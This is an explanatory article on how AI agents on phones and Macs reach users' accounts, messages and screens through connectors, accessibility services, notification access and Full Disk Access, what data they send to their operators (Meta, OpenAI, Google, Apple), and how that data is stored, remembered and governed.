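# Do AI agents on phones create hidden data-collection channels for the companies that run them?

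## What is a phone agent, and what would make its data collection hidden?

A phone agent is an AI system that carries out tasks through a person's phone, apps or accounts, rather than only answering questions. Someone might ask one to book a ride, negotiate a bill or order groceries, and the agent then reads the relevant apps and acts in them. To do this, it needs access to messages, calendars, accounts and often the screen. The agent sends much of what it reads to its operator, the company that runs the agent and the servers it depends on.

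Users can guess some of that traffic from the task, since an agent must read an inbox to sort it. A hidden channel is a flow of personal data to the operator that an ordinary user would not expect from what the operator told and showed them. It can result from a careless default setting as well as from deliberate design.

### The agent loop

Older voice assistants, such as the Siri of the 2010s, matched a spoken request to one of a limited set of pre-programmed commands, like setting a timer or calling a contact. A chatbot such as the standard version of ChatGPT can respond to almost any request, but it stops after answering. Agents use the same large language models as chatbots. Unlike chatbots, they "run in a loop", which lets them take further steps while the user isn't watching, according to Grantham-Philips's (2026) Associated Press article, *AI agents are only as good as the personal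 information you share*.

Google's help page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* lists "Order pizza for delivery" as a sample request for its Gemini agent. In a typical design, the software around the model first captures the pizza app's current screen, either as a picture or as a list of its text and buttons. It then sends the model a context containing this observation, the user's request, a record of the steps so far and any stored facts about the user. The model returns an action, such as tapping a button, typing an address or asking the user a question. The software performs the action and captures the new screen, and the cycle repeats until the order is ready or the user stops it.

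An agent's repeated observation of the screen matters more for privacy than its intelligence does. An order that takes fifteen taps may need fifteen observations, and each can include far more than the next tap requires, such as a home address, past orders, or the last digits of a bank card. None of this has to leave the phone if the model runs there, but if the model runs in a data center, as the largest models must, the phone transmits every observation.

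### The products and the parties

The first phone with an agent inside its operating system was the Nubia M153, made by the Chinese electronics maker ZTE. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, supplied the agent, Doubao. ZTE began selling the phone on December 1, 2025, for 3,499 yuan (about $505), at first only to developers and industry professionals, according to *ZTE Launches First Phone Powered by ByteDance's Doubao AI Assistant* (Li and Lv, 2025). On February 25, 2026, Google announced an early preview in which Gemini could operate food delivery, grocery and ride apps on some Samsung and Pixel phones in the United States and Korea (McCullough, 2026, *The Intelligent OS*).

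Meta launched Muse in the United States on September 8, 2026. Users talk to it in a chat thread, and Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* described it as more proactive and longer-running than typical chatbots. Apple released Siri AI as part of iOS 27 on September 14. Siri AI is partly a chatbot, but it counts as a phone agent when it draws on a user's messages and photos or takes actions across apps. OpenAI responded to Muse on September 29 with dots, agents that appear as fuzzy cartoon characters and can connect to more than 4,000 apps (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). OpenAI offered dots first to subscribers on its more expensive plans, then extended them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide on December 2 (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*).

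Besides the user and the operator, three parties have a stake in what these agents do. The operating-system maker controls what any app on the phone may access. App makers own the services the agent works in. Bystanders are people whose data the agent handles even though they didn't choose to use it, such as people who have written to the user.

One company can hold several of these positions. Google makes Android, runs Gemini, sells Pixel phones and owns Gmail. Apple makes the iPhone and its operating system, runs Siri AI, and makes the Messages and Photos apps that Siri AI searches. Meta has no phone operating system, so its iPhone app works within limits that Apple sets, but Meta owns Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta's *Introducing Muse* proposes that the agent turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list, which would make Meta both the sender and the recipient of the data. OpenAI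 depends on other firms for nearly everything its dots can reach on a phone.

These combinations matter because the companies involved can limit one another's access. An operating-system maker can restrict what an operator's app reads, and an app maker can block an agent. When Google's agent works in a Google app on Google's operating system, no other company is there to impose such limits. Business ties between companies complicate this further. For example, Apple used Google's Gemini models in training the algorithms behind Siri AI, according to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026). That arrangement does not by itself give Google any data from Siri's users.

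### What "always on" means

Muse and dots do not run on the phone itself. Phones suspend most background apps to save power, so a program that has to watch a price for a week must run elsewhere. Meta and OpenAI therefore give each user a cloud virtual machine, a software-defined computer in a data center, which the user reaches through an app on the phone. The agent keeps working when the app is closed. Voorhees (2026) found in *OpenAI's Dots* that a new dot starts with its own virtual Linux computer and little else, and requests access to more tools as its tasks require them.

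XenoSpectrum's *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026), an article on a Japanese technology site, compared Meta's technical description of the machines that run Muse with what users found when they inspected their own. One user, Rohan Adwankar, found two virtual processors, about 7.7 gibibytes of memory and roughly 100 gigabytes of lasting storage. Adwankar also noticed that a system update replaced the entire machine and attached the old storage to the new one. These observations come from individual accounts, and Meta doesn't guarantee any of the figures. But they suggest that the data is more permanent than the computer. The user's files, the credentials for connected services and the history of past work remain in the data center even when nothing is running.

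Meta's announcement describes the virtual machine as housing both the agent and the person's data. That fits where the data is stored, but some of the processing happens outside that machine. XenoSpectrum, drawing on Meta's technical account, noted that the web browser runs in a separate virtual environment and that the data the model needs leaves the user's machine by a dedicated route to be processed elsewhere.

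Gemini's screen automation can also continue after the user closes the chat, but it operates apps inside what Google calls a virtual phone environment on the device. Siri AI mostly waits for the user to speak or press a button.

### App isolation and encryption

Android and iOS run every app in a sandbox. Each app has its own storage, and the operating system blocks it from reading the storage or memory of other apps, so a banking app cannot read WhatsApp messages. To use things that many apps share, such as contacts, photos or location, an app has to request a permission, which the user grants or refuses. The scheme relies on each app having a fairly narrow purpose, so that a user can judge, for example, whether a map app needs their location.

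A phone agent is general-purpose. Google's *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence* gives an example in which Gemini finds a class syllabus in Gmail and puts the required books in a shopping cart. This ordinary task moves information from a private mailbox to a shop, which is the kind of transfer that sandboxes exist to prevent. An agent can move data between apps in several ways, which differ in who has agreed to allow it.

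With AppFunctions, an Android feature that McCullough presented in February, an app's developer chooses which functions and data to expose to agents. Samsung did this with its photo gallery, so a user can ask Gemini for pictures of a cat and see them in the Gemini app. The function runs on the phone, but the photos still pass from one company's app to another's. Screen automation doesn't require the developer to do anything. One permission lets Gemini read and interact with what other apps display, which Google tries to limit by supporting only selected apps and restricting the agent to those relevant to the task. The Doubao phone gave its agent the most access. Sacks (2026), in *China’s Agentic AI Controversy*, compared this access to a master key, since the agent could see the screen and all app content and could tap as if it were the user.

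Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, has warned that agents threaten to "break the blood-brain barrier between the application layer and the OS layer". Whittaker has an interest here, since Signal promotes itself on secrecy, but the concern extends well beyond messaging. Chen Tianhao, a professor at Tsinghua University whom Sacks cites, observed that people who want convenience end up giving a single agent information that was once scattered across many apps. A pharmacy order, a calendar entry and a message to a sister may each reveal little on their own but can reveal a pregnancy when combined.

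End-to-end encryption does not solve this. In services such as Signal and WhatsApp, only the devices of the people talking can decrypt the messages, and the company's servers pass along text that they cannot read. The recipient's phone then decrypts each message and shows it as ordinary text on the screen, and often in a notification preview as well. An agent with access to either one can read it. If the agent sends that text to a server for its model, the text is encrypted again on the way, but that server can decrypt it. This happens without breaking the original encryption, and the person who wrote the message has no way of noticing.

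People can also message the agent itself, Muse, inside WhatsApp. Meta's machine is then the other party to the conversation, so end-to-end encryption could not keep the text from it.

### Four tests for a flow of data

Public arguments about phone agents tend to run together four questions that can have different answers.

1. Does data leave the user's control? It does once a copy sits on a machine that someone else runs. Ebrahim Bagheri, of the University of Toronto, told Grantham-Philips that users can withdraw an agent's access later, but that there is "no taking back" what it has already seen.
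2. Can the operator read it? This concerns technical ability, whatever the operator promises about its conduct.
3. May the operator use it beyond the task, for instance to train models or choose advertisements? The answer lies in terms of service and default settings.
4. Would an ordinary user know? A sentence deep in a privacy policy does not settle this one.

Data can leave a phone without becoming accessible to the company that runs the agent. Siri AI sends some requests to Apple's servers, but Apple (2026) states that the system handling them neither stores personal data nor makes it accessible to Apple. A company may also have access to data but limit how it uses it, as with Meta's Muse. Meta plans a confidential version secured by a key that only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it", which implies that the standard version has no such barrier. Meta promises not to share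 conversations with its advertising systems, but Axios reported that by default it can use the queries that people send to its models unless they switch this off.

The fourth test determines whether a channel is hidden, and the other three determine how much that matters. A data flow can be large and readable yet entirely open, or small and lawful yet surprising to nearly everyone it concerns.

*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, helps explain why a user who has agreed to a task might still be surprised by the data collection involved. It defines privacy as information flowing according to the norms of the setting it came from, rather than as secrecy or simple control over information. Judging a flow requires knowing whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it passes. For example,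 a patient tells a doctor about an illness in confidence. If the doctor then tells the patient's employer, the patient has been wronged because the recipient and the terms have changed, even though the information is the same.

One of Meta's examples illustrates the theory. Meta suggests that Muse can remember the dietary restrictions of a user's friends before it sends out dinner invitations. The friends shared this information so that the host could cook for them, and few would object to Muse using it to plan a menu, which serves the same purpose. Training a model on it, or inferring a friend's religion or health from it, would be a new flow with a different purpose, which the host's agreement to a dinner plan does not cover. It is also unclear whether the host is entitled to agree to this, because the information is about the friends. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic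 AI respect our needs for privacy* raises a similar question about the data of a user's family and employer.

A fair objection to Nissenbaum's theory is that it relies on existing norms, and norms for phone agents have hardly formed. Applying it may mean rejecting anything new, including practices that people later welcome, as they did spam filters that scan their mail. Nissenbaum allows for this by saying that a new flow of information can be legitimate if it serves the values and purposes of its setting better than the old practice did. The theory therefore doesn't rule out phone agents, but each use of the data needs its own justification, and the fact that the user turned the agent on won't justify every use.

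### Phones before agents

Phones sent data to their makers long before any of these products existed. In 2021, researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Trinity College Dublin studied telemetry, the technical reports that devices send home automatically, on Samsung, Xiaomi, Huawei and Realme's versions of Android and on two independent versions, LineageOS and e/OS. The University of Edinburgh reported that even when the phones were minimally configured and idle, every version except e/OS sent substantial amounts of information to the system's developer and to outside companies such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook.

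The same five systems collected a list of every app on the phone, which can reveal an interest in mental health, a religion or a dating life. The Xiaomi phone sent Xiaomi details of each app screen the user viewed, including when and for how long. On the Huawei phone, a keyboard sent Microsoft data showing when the user was writing a text. Users could not opt out, and Doug Leith, one of the researchers, thought privacy experts had missed the practice because they were focused on web cookies and badly behaved apps. Under the fourth test, then, phones have had hidden channels for at least five years.

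Telemetry of this kind mostly recorded which apps people used and when. It could reveal that someone had opened a therapy app, whereas an agent working in that app would read what the person wrote there. e/OS showed that a phone can work without sending such reports. An agent whose model runs on a server has no equivalent setting, because it must send data at every step.

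## How does an agent get into accounts, messages and apps?

An agent can pass on only the data it can reach, which it can do in several ways. It can connect to accounts on other companies' servers without going through the phone, or it can read the phone's screen, notifications or stored data. These routes overlap, so a user who keeps an agent out of a messaging app may still expose the same messages through notifications or a laptop.

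### Connectors and their scopes

Most connectors use OAuth, an open standard that lets one service access a user's account on another without receiving the password. When someone connects Gmail to an agent, the agent's app opens a Google page that names the agent and lists the permissions it requests. If the user agrees, Google issues the operator's server an access token, a string of characters that the server attaches to every later request. Google checks the token and sends the mail from its data centers to the operator's, without routing it through the phone.

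The list on Google's page reflects the scopes the operator asked for. A scope is a named permission that comes with the token, and the service rejects any request outside it. Gmail's `gmail.send` scope lets an agent send messages without reading any. `gmail.metadata` lets it see senders and subject lines but not message text, and `gmail.readonly` lets it read the whole mailbox. Each service decides how narrow its scopes are. Google Drive has one that limits an app to files the user picks or the app created. Gmail has no scope for a single correspondent or folder, so an agent looking for one airline confirmation gets a token that can read every message in the account.

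Operators can add their own limits. Meta lets people choose whether Muse may only read their email or also send it, and Axios reported that users can narrow a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. Gmail offers separate scopes for reading and sending, but none for a single task or period of time, so Meta's own software has to enforce those limits.

Meta also tries to keep the tokens away from the agent. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes a walled-off section of each user's virtual machine where Muse works, with the credentials stored outside it. *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) reports that a separate program called Sentinel checks Muse's traffic and inserts the real token only as a request leaves. This makes it harder for an attacker who tricks the agent to steal a token, but the token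 still gives access to the same amount of mail.

Connectors keep working in the background, so an agent can check an inbox even while the phone is off. An access token usually expires within hours, but services commonly issue a refresh token with it, which the operator's server can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again. A user can end this access in the agent's app, which relies on the operator to discard the tokens, or in their Google account settings, after which Google rejects the tokens. Neither step deletes messages the operator has already copied.

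Some connectors don't use OAuth. Sheasha wrote that Muse can build its own connectors for any service that offers a programming interface. These connectors may use an API key, a long password that a service issues to a program, and many such keys give the program full access to the account. Columbus pointed out that an API key creates no OAuth grant, so company security teams that monitor only those grants will miss it. Individuals can miss it too, because the key won't appear in an account's usual list of connected apps. To cut off the agent for certain, the user has to delete the key at the service that issued it.

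### A browser with the user's logins

Many websites offer no connector, so the agent signs in to them through a browser. Muse's browser runs in Meta's data center. When someone types a password into this browser, Meta puts it in secure storage, where Muse can use it without reading it.

After a login, the website gives the browser a session cookie, a small piece of data that marks it as signed in. The site treats the agent as the user. No scopes limit this access, so an agent that logs in to a shop to return a pair of shoes can also open the order history, saved addresses and any messages to sellers. Hiding the password from the model prevents the model from leaking it, but the model still receives the contents of any page it opens.

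The user can choose which sites to sign in to, but usually can't limit the agent to certain pages within a site. Approval requests restrict what the agent does more than what it reads. Meta's examples of actions that require approval are sending an email and making a purchase.

A session can last for weeks, and it is stored on the operator's machine, so deleting the agent's app from the phone doesn't end it. The user has to sign out through the agent or end the session on the website's security page, where the agent may appear as an unfamiliar computer. Changing the password also works on sites that then sign out every device.

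### Accessibility services

On Android, an agent can also operate the apps on the phone through an accessibility service. Android provides these services for software such as screen readers, which read the display aloud to blind people. Only the user can turn one on, in the device settings, according to Google's developer reference page, *AccessibilityService*. Android then notifies the service of events in other apps, such as a tap, a change of text or a new window.

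A service that has declared the capability can also request the content of a window as a tree, a structured list of the buttons, fields and labels on the screen with their text and positions. It can tap and swipe on the user's behalf and take screenshots. Android blocks screenshots of windows that an app has marked as secure, as banking apps often do, but that mark doesn't hide the text in the tree.

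The tree suits a language model well because it contains the exact wording of a button and the place to tap, which the model would otherwise have to work out from a picture. It is also smaller than an image, so it takes less computation to process. The makers of the other apps don't have to build anything, because they have already labeled their buttons for screen readers.

The user approves the service as a whole, but its developer can restrict it to named apps. Droidcon's tutorial *The Android API That Can See Everything* (2025) limits its sample service to YouTube and Gmail. Without such a list, the service monitors every app. According to Google's reference page, a service can also change the list while running. The restriction therefore depends on the developer, and a user who has seen it can't be sure that it still applies later.

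An accessibility service runs in the background until the user turns it off in the settings or it disables itself. Turning it off ends its access immediately but does not delete data it has already sent to the operator.

iPhone apps have no equivalent route, since Apple builds the iPhone's screen reader itself and doesn't let other companies' apps read or operate one another. The Mac is more permissive. An app with the Mac's Accessibility permission can run scripts and system commands to control the computer, according to Apple's *App privacy access settings*.

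### The cost of closing the accessibility route

Google has tried for years to restrict accessibility services to their original purpose of helping people with disabilities. In 2017 it gave developers 30 days' notice of a ban on other uses, then paused the ban to consider "responsible and innovative" uses, Android Police (2017) reported. Password managers, automation tools and many other ordinary apps had come to rely on these services.

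Google's current rule targets agents more directly. *Use of the AccessibilityService API*, a policy for apps in Google's Play store, prohibits any use of the interface that lets an app "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions". An app may still follow a fixed rule that a person wrote, such as muting the phone whenever a calendar event begins. The ban's wording took effect on January 28, 2026. Google's *Permissions and APIs that Access Sensitive Information* (2025) justified it by saying that autonomous apps could change settings without permission, get around Android's privacy controls and act without the user's knowledge.

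Verified accessibility tools are exempt if their primary purpose is to help disabled people. Google specifically excludes general voice-activated assistants, even those that help some people with motor impairments. Yet someone with a severe tremor might benefit more from an agent that orders groceries on request than from a tool that makes each of the fifteen taps easier. Under Google's rule, that person can get such an agent through this route only if a company builds one mainly for disabled people, who are a smaller market.

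The exclusion is still understandable, because almost any agent helps some disabled people and a looser test would let nearly every operator claim the exemption. But Google isn't neutral, because its own Gemini operates apps through a separate Android permission and doesn't need the accessibility interface. The policy also covers only apps distributed through the Play store.

Technical restrictions can do more damage than store policies. Advanced Protection is an optional Android mode with stronger security. In a test version of Android 17, it blocks every app that isn't classified as an accessibility tool from using the accessibility interface, according to Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps*. Android Authority's *Android's Advanced Protection Mode now targets your favorite customization, automation apps* (2026) found, while the feature was in development,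 that it also revokes permissions users have already granted. A journalist with limited use of their hands who depends on an automation app without that classification would have to choose between the app and Advanced Protection.

App makers face a similar choice. Whittaker (2026), in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, objected that agents use accessibility settings as a "skeleton key" and called for tools to keep agents out. But if Signal hid its messages from all accessibility services, blind users couldn't read them either.

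A screen reader and an agent request the same accessibility tree, but a screen reader can turn the text into speech on the phone, while most agents send it to a server. Restricting where apps can send the text would therefore do less harm to people who rely on screen readers than restricting which apps can read it. It could still affect some tools for blind people, which now use cloud models to describe pictures.

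### Screen reading

An agent built into the operating system doesn't need an accessibility service. Gemini and Siri AI can capture the display directly when the user asks about something on it. The user approves this by turning on the assistant and making the request. The capture can include everything visible, so someone who asks about a restaurant mentioned in a group chat can also expose the rest of the conversation on the screen.

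Whittaker wrote that the captured data becomes available to whatever local database or remote server the assistant is using, and that the app it came from can no longer control it. Signal's engineers spent months examining both systems to find out what happens when an assistant reads an app, because the companies had published too little about it.

Other companies' apps have to ask for permission more often. On recent versions of Android, an app must get consent for each new screen-capture session, and the user can often choose to share a single app instead of the whole screen. An iPhone app can record other apps only after the user starts a broadcast, and iOS shows an indicator while it lasts.

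A Mac app can keep permission to record the screen and audio indefinitely, but macOS periodically asks the user to confirm it. The prompt warns that the recording can include "personal or sensitive information that may be visible or audible". Apple made these reminders less frequent for apps in regular use, but users couldn't turn them off permanently, according to MacRumors' *Apple Tweaks Screen Recording App Permissions to Decrease Popup Frequency* (2024).

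Withdrawing a screen permission prevents new captures but does not affect images the agent has already sent or descriptions of those images in its memory.

### Notification access

Android has a separate permission for access to notifications. According to Android Authority, it lets an app read or act on all notifications, and the user must grant it manually in the settings. An app with this permission can run a service that the system calls whenever a notification appears, disappears or changes rank, as described in Google's *NotificationListenerService*. Recent versions of Android also let the user exclude individual apps' notifications, though this takes some searching in the menus.

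Notification access reveals less than screen reading at any one moment. It shows an agent only the previews of incoming messages, not older history. But it works continuously, even when the messaging app is closed and the user is asleep. After a few months, an agent could have collected the incoming side of most of a person's conversations. The agent may also be able to reply, since many notifications have a reply button.

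Malware exploited notification access before agents used it. MITRE's *Access Notifications*, an entry in a public catalog of attack techniques, lists the spyware Hornbill, which monitored WhatsApp notifications, and the banking trojan SharkBot, which used the notification reply feature. Since Android 15, Google has blocked apps that the system doesn't trust from reading notifications containing one-time login codes, according to Android Authority's *Android 16 automatically hides some sensitive notifications from the lock screen* (2025). The restriction doesn't cover ordinary messages.

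Gemini has no access to notifications by default, but users can grant it through a companion feature called Utilities. Gemini can then read, summarize and reply to notifications, including those from WhatsApp and Signal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, searched Google's documentation for an explanation of what Utilities collects or sends to Google and found none. To revoke the access, users have to remove it from the Google app in Android's settings, which they could easily miss if they are looking for an entry called Gemini.

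### How an encrypted message reaches an agent

Suppose Ana uses Signal to tell her brother Ben that her biopsy is on Tuesday. The Signal app on Ben's phone decrypts the message when it arrives.

To alert Ben, the app then sends Android a notification containing Ana's name and the first words of her message. Android displays the notification and also passes it to any agent with notification access. When Ben opens the chat, Signal shows the full message on the screen. If an assistant captured the screen at that moment, a model could read the message from the image. Signal now tries to block such captures by default, according to Whittaker, but Ben can turn that protection off.

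Neither route requires the key, because the agent receives the text after the app has decrypted it. Nabil Benamar writes in CircleID's *AI Agents and the End of Endpoint Privacy* that encryption "protects the pipe, not the endpoint". Ana's settings don't change what Ben's agent can read. If she set the message to disappear after a day, Signal would delete its copies but not a copy held by the agent.

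### Content that apps give to the operating system

Developers also deliberately make app data available to the phone. An iPhone app can add text from its notes, messages or documents to an index on the device, so that they appear when the user searches with Apple's Spotlight. Apple combined Spotlight with Siri in iOS 27 (Klosowski, 2026, *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access*). An AI model can now answer questions using text that developers indexed to help people find files.

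Developers can give agents access to an app's actions as well as its content. With Apple's App Intents, an app declares what it can do, such as sending a message, and what information each action requires. Siri AI can then run the action without tapping through the app. Android's AppFunctions, which Samsung used to open its photo gallery to Gemini, work similarly.

This can be the narrowest way into an app, because the agent receives only what the developer chose to offer. A banking app could offer its branch locations and nothing about the customer's account. The weakness is that the developer makes most of the decision, and the user may never be asked about a particular app. *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* (Heer, 2026) reports that Siri on the Mac has access to apps unless the user excludes them. Excluding an app is simple for someone who knows about the setting.

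The rules for approving an agent's actions are also unsettled. A developer asked in *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions*, a post on Apple's developer forum, whether App Intents include a standard way to require the user's approval or whether each app must build its own. If each app builds its own, apps will differ in whether they require approval before an irreversible step.

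### The privileges of a phone maker's own agent

The routes described so far use permissions that someone other than the phone maker can grant, but Android also has permissions that a user can't give to an ordinary app. It reserves these for software digitally signed by the phone maker, or for apps that the system has assigned a special role. One lets software insert taps and keystrokes into any app. Another, which Android Authority found while Google was developing it, lets an app read sensitive notifications that Android hides from other apps.

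A phone maker can give such privileges to its own agent or to a partner's, as ZTE did with ByteDance's Doubao. The user may then give approval just by buying the phone and accepting its terms during setup. Android doesn't have to show a separate prompt for each app or each kind of data, and the agent can work in the background for as long as the maker allows. The user can turn off the features that the maker provides a switch for, but may not be able to remove the software. EFF found that whether people can delete the Gemini app depends on their phone model.

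A privileged agent doesn't have to use all the access it has, and Google has published limits for Gemini. According to Google's *Android's Agentic Future*, Gemini starts automating an app only when the user tells it to, and it can use only the apps the user allows. While it works, the user can watch its progress, and a marker they can't dismiss stays at the top of the screen. Google also plans to list which assistants were active in the past 24 hours and which apps they used.

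These indicators are better than those an accessibility service provides. But they apply to app automation, and Google has other features, such as Magic Cue, that make suggestions from the user's data without waiting for a command. Google also sets the limits itself, and no other company enforces them.

### How a Mac app extends the agent's reach

On an iPhone, Meta's app can't open Apple's Messages. But many people also receive their texts on a Mac, where the Messages app stores conversations in a database file. On September 17, 2026, nine days after launching Muse, Meta released a Mac version. With the user's permission, it can read local files, Messages, Notes and Calendar. Columbus found that it keeps running after the user closes its window. So a phone agent can obtain years of the phone's text messages from a Mac, without any change to the phone's settings.

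macOS does protect the database. The developer Manton Reece added code to a Mac app to see whether it could read Messages without permission, and macOS refused, as Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, described. Reece then tried to reach the file indirectly, by having the app control another program that might already have access. macOS displayed a prompt asking the user to approve this. Reece concluded that an app can't read the database unless the user has granted Full Disk Access.

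Full Disk Access is the broadest of the Mac's privacy permissions. According to Apple's settings guide, it gives an app access to all the files on the computer, including data from Mail, Messages, Safari and other apps. It also covers Time Machine backups, which may contain files the user has since deleted, and some administrative settings for everyone who uses that Mac.

Apple says that Full Disk Access exists so that backup programs can work, but many other apps need it too. Tsai (2026), who develops several of them, explains why in *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*. Tsai's spam filter has to read the user's mail, but macOS offers no permission for mail alone, so the filter must request access that also covers text messages and browsing history.

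When an app wants to see a person's contacts, macOS shows a standard prompt with the app's reason, but it has no such prompt for Full Disk Access. The app can only open the right settings page and give its own instructions, and the user then adds the app to a list and turns on its access. The explanation therefore comes mostly from the company that wants the data. Tsai noted that the user has no way to see afterwards which files the app opened.

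Muse also has a Messages connector in its own settings, and Heer reported that Meta says both the connector and Full Disk Access must be on before Muse can read texts. macOS enforces Full Disk Access, while Meta's own software enforces the connector setting. Meta and one journalist have disagreed publicly about whether he turned both on. Turning off Full Disk Access stops Muse from reading more messages, but it doesn't remove those Muse has already copied to Meta's data center.

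On October 2, 2026, Apple announced that it would make Full Disk Access harder to grant. In *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access*, Gruber (2026) quoted Apple's promise that users could grant it "only with very explicit user action". Apple cited the growing autonomy of AI agents as a reason, and added that access to a communication app also affects the people the user communicates with.

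A stronger warning may prevent some accidental approvals. Tsai objected that it leaves the choice unchanged, because people who install Muse probably want it to read some of their mail or messages but can still share only everything or nothing. Heer worried that Apple would exempt Siri from the new requests, putting rival agents at a further disadvantage. A separate permission for Messages, with a standard prompt, would partly address both objections. It would also expose less data than a frightening warning that people click through.

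### The routes compared

"Breadth" means what an agent can reach once the user has approved the route. The table alone doesn't show which routes matter most, because a narrow route to a medical account can matter more than a broad one to a spare phone.

| Route | Breadth | Visibility to the user | Ease of restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connector using OAuth | One service, within the approved scopes | Good at first, with a consent page and a list of connected apps; later reading is less visible | Easy to revoke; often hard to limit to particular messages |
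| Connector using an API key | One service, often the whole account | Low; usually missing from lists of connected apps | Moderate; the user must delete the key at the service |
| Browser with stored logins | Everything the user can open on each site | Moderate; may appear as another signed-in device | Easy by site, difficult within a site |
| Android accessibility service | Potentially the text and controls of every app | Low once it is on | Easy to switch off; the developer controls any limit to certain apps |
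| Screen reading | Whatever is on the display, including other people's messages | Good when the user requests it or an indicator shows; lower with a lasting permission | Moderate; depends on the system and on whether apps block capture |
| Android notification access | Incoming notifications from all apps, except some login codes | Low; continues while other apps are closed | Easy to switch off; possible but obscure by app |
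| Indexed content and app actions | What each developer chose to provide | Low; often on by default | Easy by app where the system offers a switch |
| Phone maker's privileges | Potentially the whole phone | Varies; the maker decides what to show | Limited to the controls that the maker provides |
| Full Disk Access on a Mac | All files, including messages, mail and backups | Deliberate to grant, but no record of which files the app read | Easy to switch off; impossible to limit to one kind of data |

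## What reaches the operator, and what may it do with the data?

An agent rarely reads everything it can reach, but even an ordinary errand can involve a lot of personal information. The data its operator receives depends on the task and how the agent carries it out. The operator's own terms largely determine what it may do with that data afterward.

### Arranging a dinner

Suppose Priya asks a cloud-based agent to find an evening next week for dinner with her friend Sam and to book a restaurant they would both like. She has connected her contacts, calendar and messages to the agent, which uses a browser for everything else. The details differ between products.

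The operator receives her request along with her account name, the time and usually an internet address that gives her rough location. Before passing the request to the model, the software adds facts it has stored about her, such as a shellfish allergy.

The agent then looks up Sam. Priya has two contacts called Sam, so the model receives both entries, with phone numbers, home addresses and a note about one Sam's new baby. The agent then checks her calendar. It needs only the hours when she is busy to find a free evening, but a calendar connector may also return titles and guest lists. In Priya's case, the model receives the entries for a job interview on Tuesday and a therapy session on Wednesday.

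The agent searches Priya's messages with Sam to find out what Sam likes to eat. In one, Sam mentions giving up meat. The messages around it are about Sam's divorce. The agent then opens a booking site. Every page it views there, including Priya's past reservations, reaches the model as a screenshot or text. It uses both home addresses to choose a restaurant between them, messages Sam to suggest Thursday, and reads the reply.

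The restaurant wants a deposit. Meta lets Muse pay through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe, which creates a card number that works only once. The restaurant doesn't see Priya's real card number, and Meta says Muse can't either. But the confirmation page still shows where she is eating, when, and how much she paid.

Some of the data goes to other companies. The restaurant needs a name, a phone number and any allergies, but an app the user has connected can receive more than these details. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, as it stood in August 2026, such an app may get relevant parts of the conversation, existing memories, device information and an approximate location. The app's maker then handles the data under its own terms. Priya's allergy could reach a booking app from the agent's memory even if she hadn't mentioned it that day.

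Once the agent has booked the table, the operator may hold the conversation, the screenshots, new memory entries and a log of each action. Muse gives users an audit trail of everything it has done and plans to do. The trail helps Priya catch mistakes, but it is also a lasting record of whom she met and where. According to Sheasha, Muse sends some data out of the user's virtual machine for telemetry, in addition to what the model needs.

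### How incidental data accumulates

Suppose, for illustration, that the errand takes 24 steps: two lookups in the contacts, two in the calendar, four searches of the messages, twelve web pages, two exchanges with Sam, and two steps to pay and confirm. If each search returns 25 messages, the model reads 100 messages, though one would have been enough to show that Sam doesn't eat meat.

The software usually sends the record of earlier steps with every call to the model, so it sends most of these observations more than once. In the simplest design, the first observation goes out with all 24 calls, the second with 23, and so on, so 24 observations result in 300 transmissions (24 × 25 ÷ 2). Real systems often trim or summarize the record to save money. The repeats contain nothing new for the operator, but each call creates another chance for a copy to be stored through logging, safety checks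 or error reporting.

The dinner required only a free evening, a way to reach Sam, two people's diets, their rough locations and a payment. The therapy session, the interview, the other Sam and the divorce were incidental. A calendar connector that returned only free and busy hours would have kept the therapy session and the interview from the model.

It isn't always clear in advance what a task needs, though. If Sam had mentioned a babysitter who leaves at ten, a good assistant would book an early table, but it could only learn this by reading the messages. As Grantham-Philips wrote, agents perform better the more they know about a user, and perhaps about the user's friends and family. This is a good reason to let an agent read widely, but a weaker reason to keep what it reads, since the agent no longer needs the babysitter's hours after Thursday.

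People already type other people's contact details into chatbots. Tech Brew cited a Washington Post analysis of almost 50,000 ChatGPT conversations in which users had shared more than 550 different email addresses and 76 phone numbers. An agent could obtain as many from a single address book without anyone typing them.

### What stays in memory

After the dinner, the agent might store that Sam is vegetarian, which would be useful next time. It might also store that Priya is looking for a new job, which she never told it but it inferred from one calendar entry. If she later deletes the entry, the inference can remain.

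ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, files and content from connected apps such as Gmail, though it doesn't retain every detail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Some sensitive sources and some app calls block new memories, according to OpenAI's August page on connected apps. OpenAI has also been moving toward memories that users don't request. Caswell's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* describes a newer system, Dreaming, which combines information from past conversations and updates it automatically. OpenAI has acknowledged that users can't see all of the resulting profile, which makes it hard for them to correct a wrong inference.

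According to Meta, Muse learns about users and the people they interact with from public information as well as from what users share. Its notes on Sam could therefore combine Priya's messages with Sam's public profiles. Users can tell Muse to "forget" specific things it has learned, but they first have to know what those are. Priya can ask it to forget its notes on Sam, but Sam has no comparable control over her agent and may not know the notes exist.

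### The operators' terms compared

Much of what the companies have published covers their AI products in general, and some of it was written before the agents it may now apply to. The table lists the companies' stated positions on training, human review and storage, with dates.

| Agent | Model training | Human review | Storage and deletion | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | On by default; users can opt out | Not mentioned in Meta's launch announcement | Users can delete message history and ask Muse to forget things; Meta's general policy gives no retention period | July to October 2026 |
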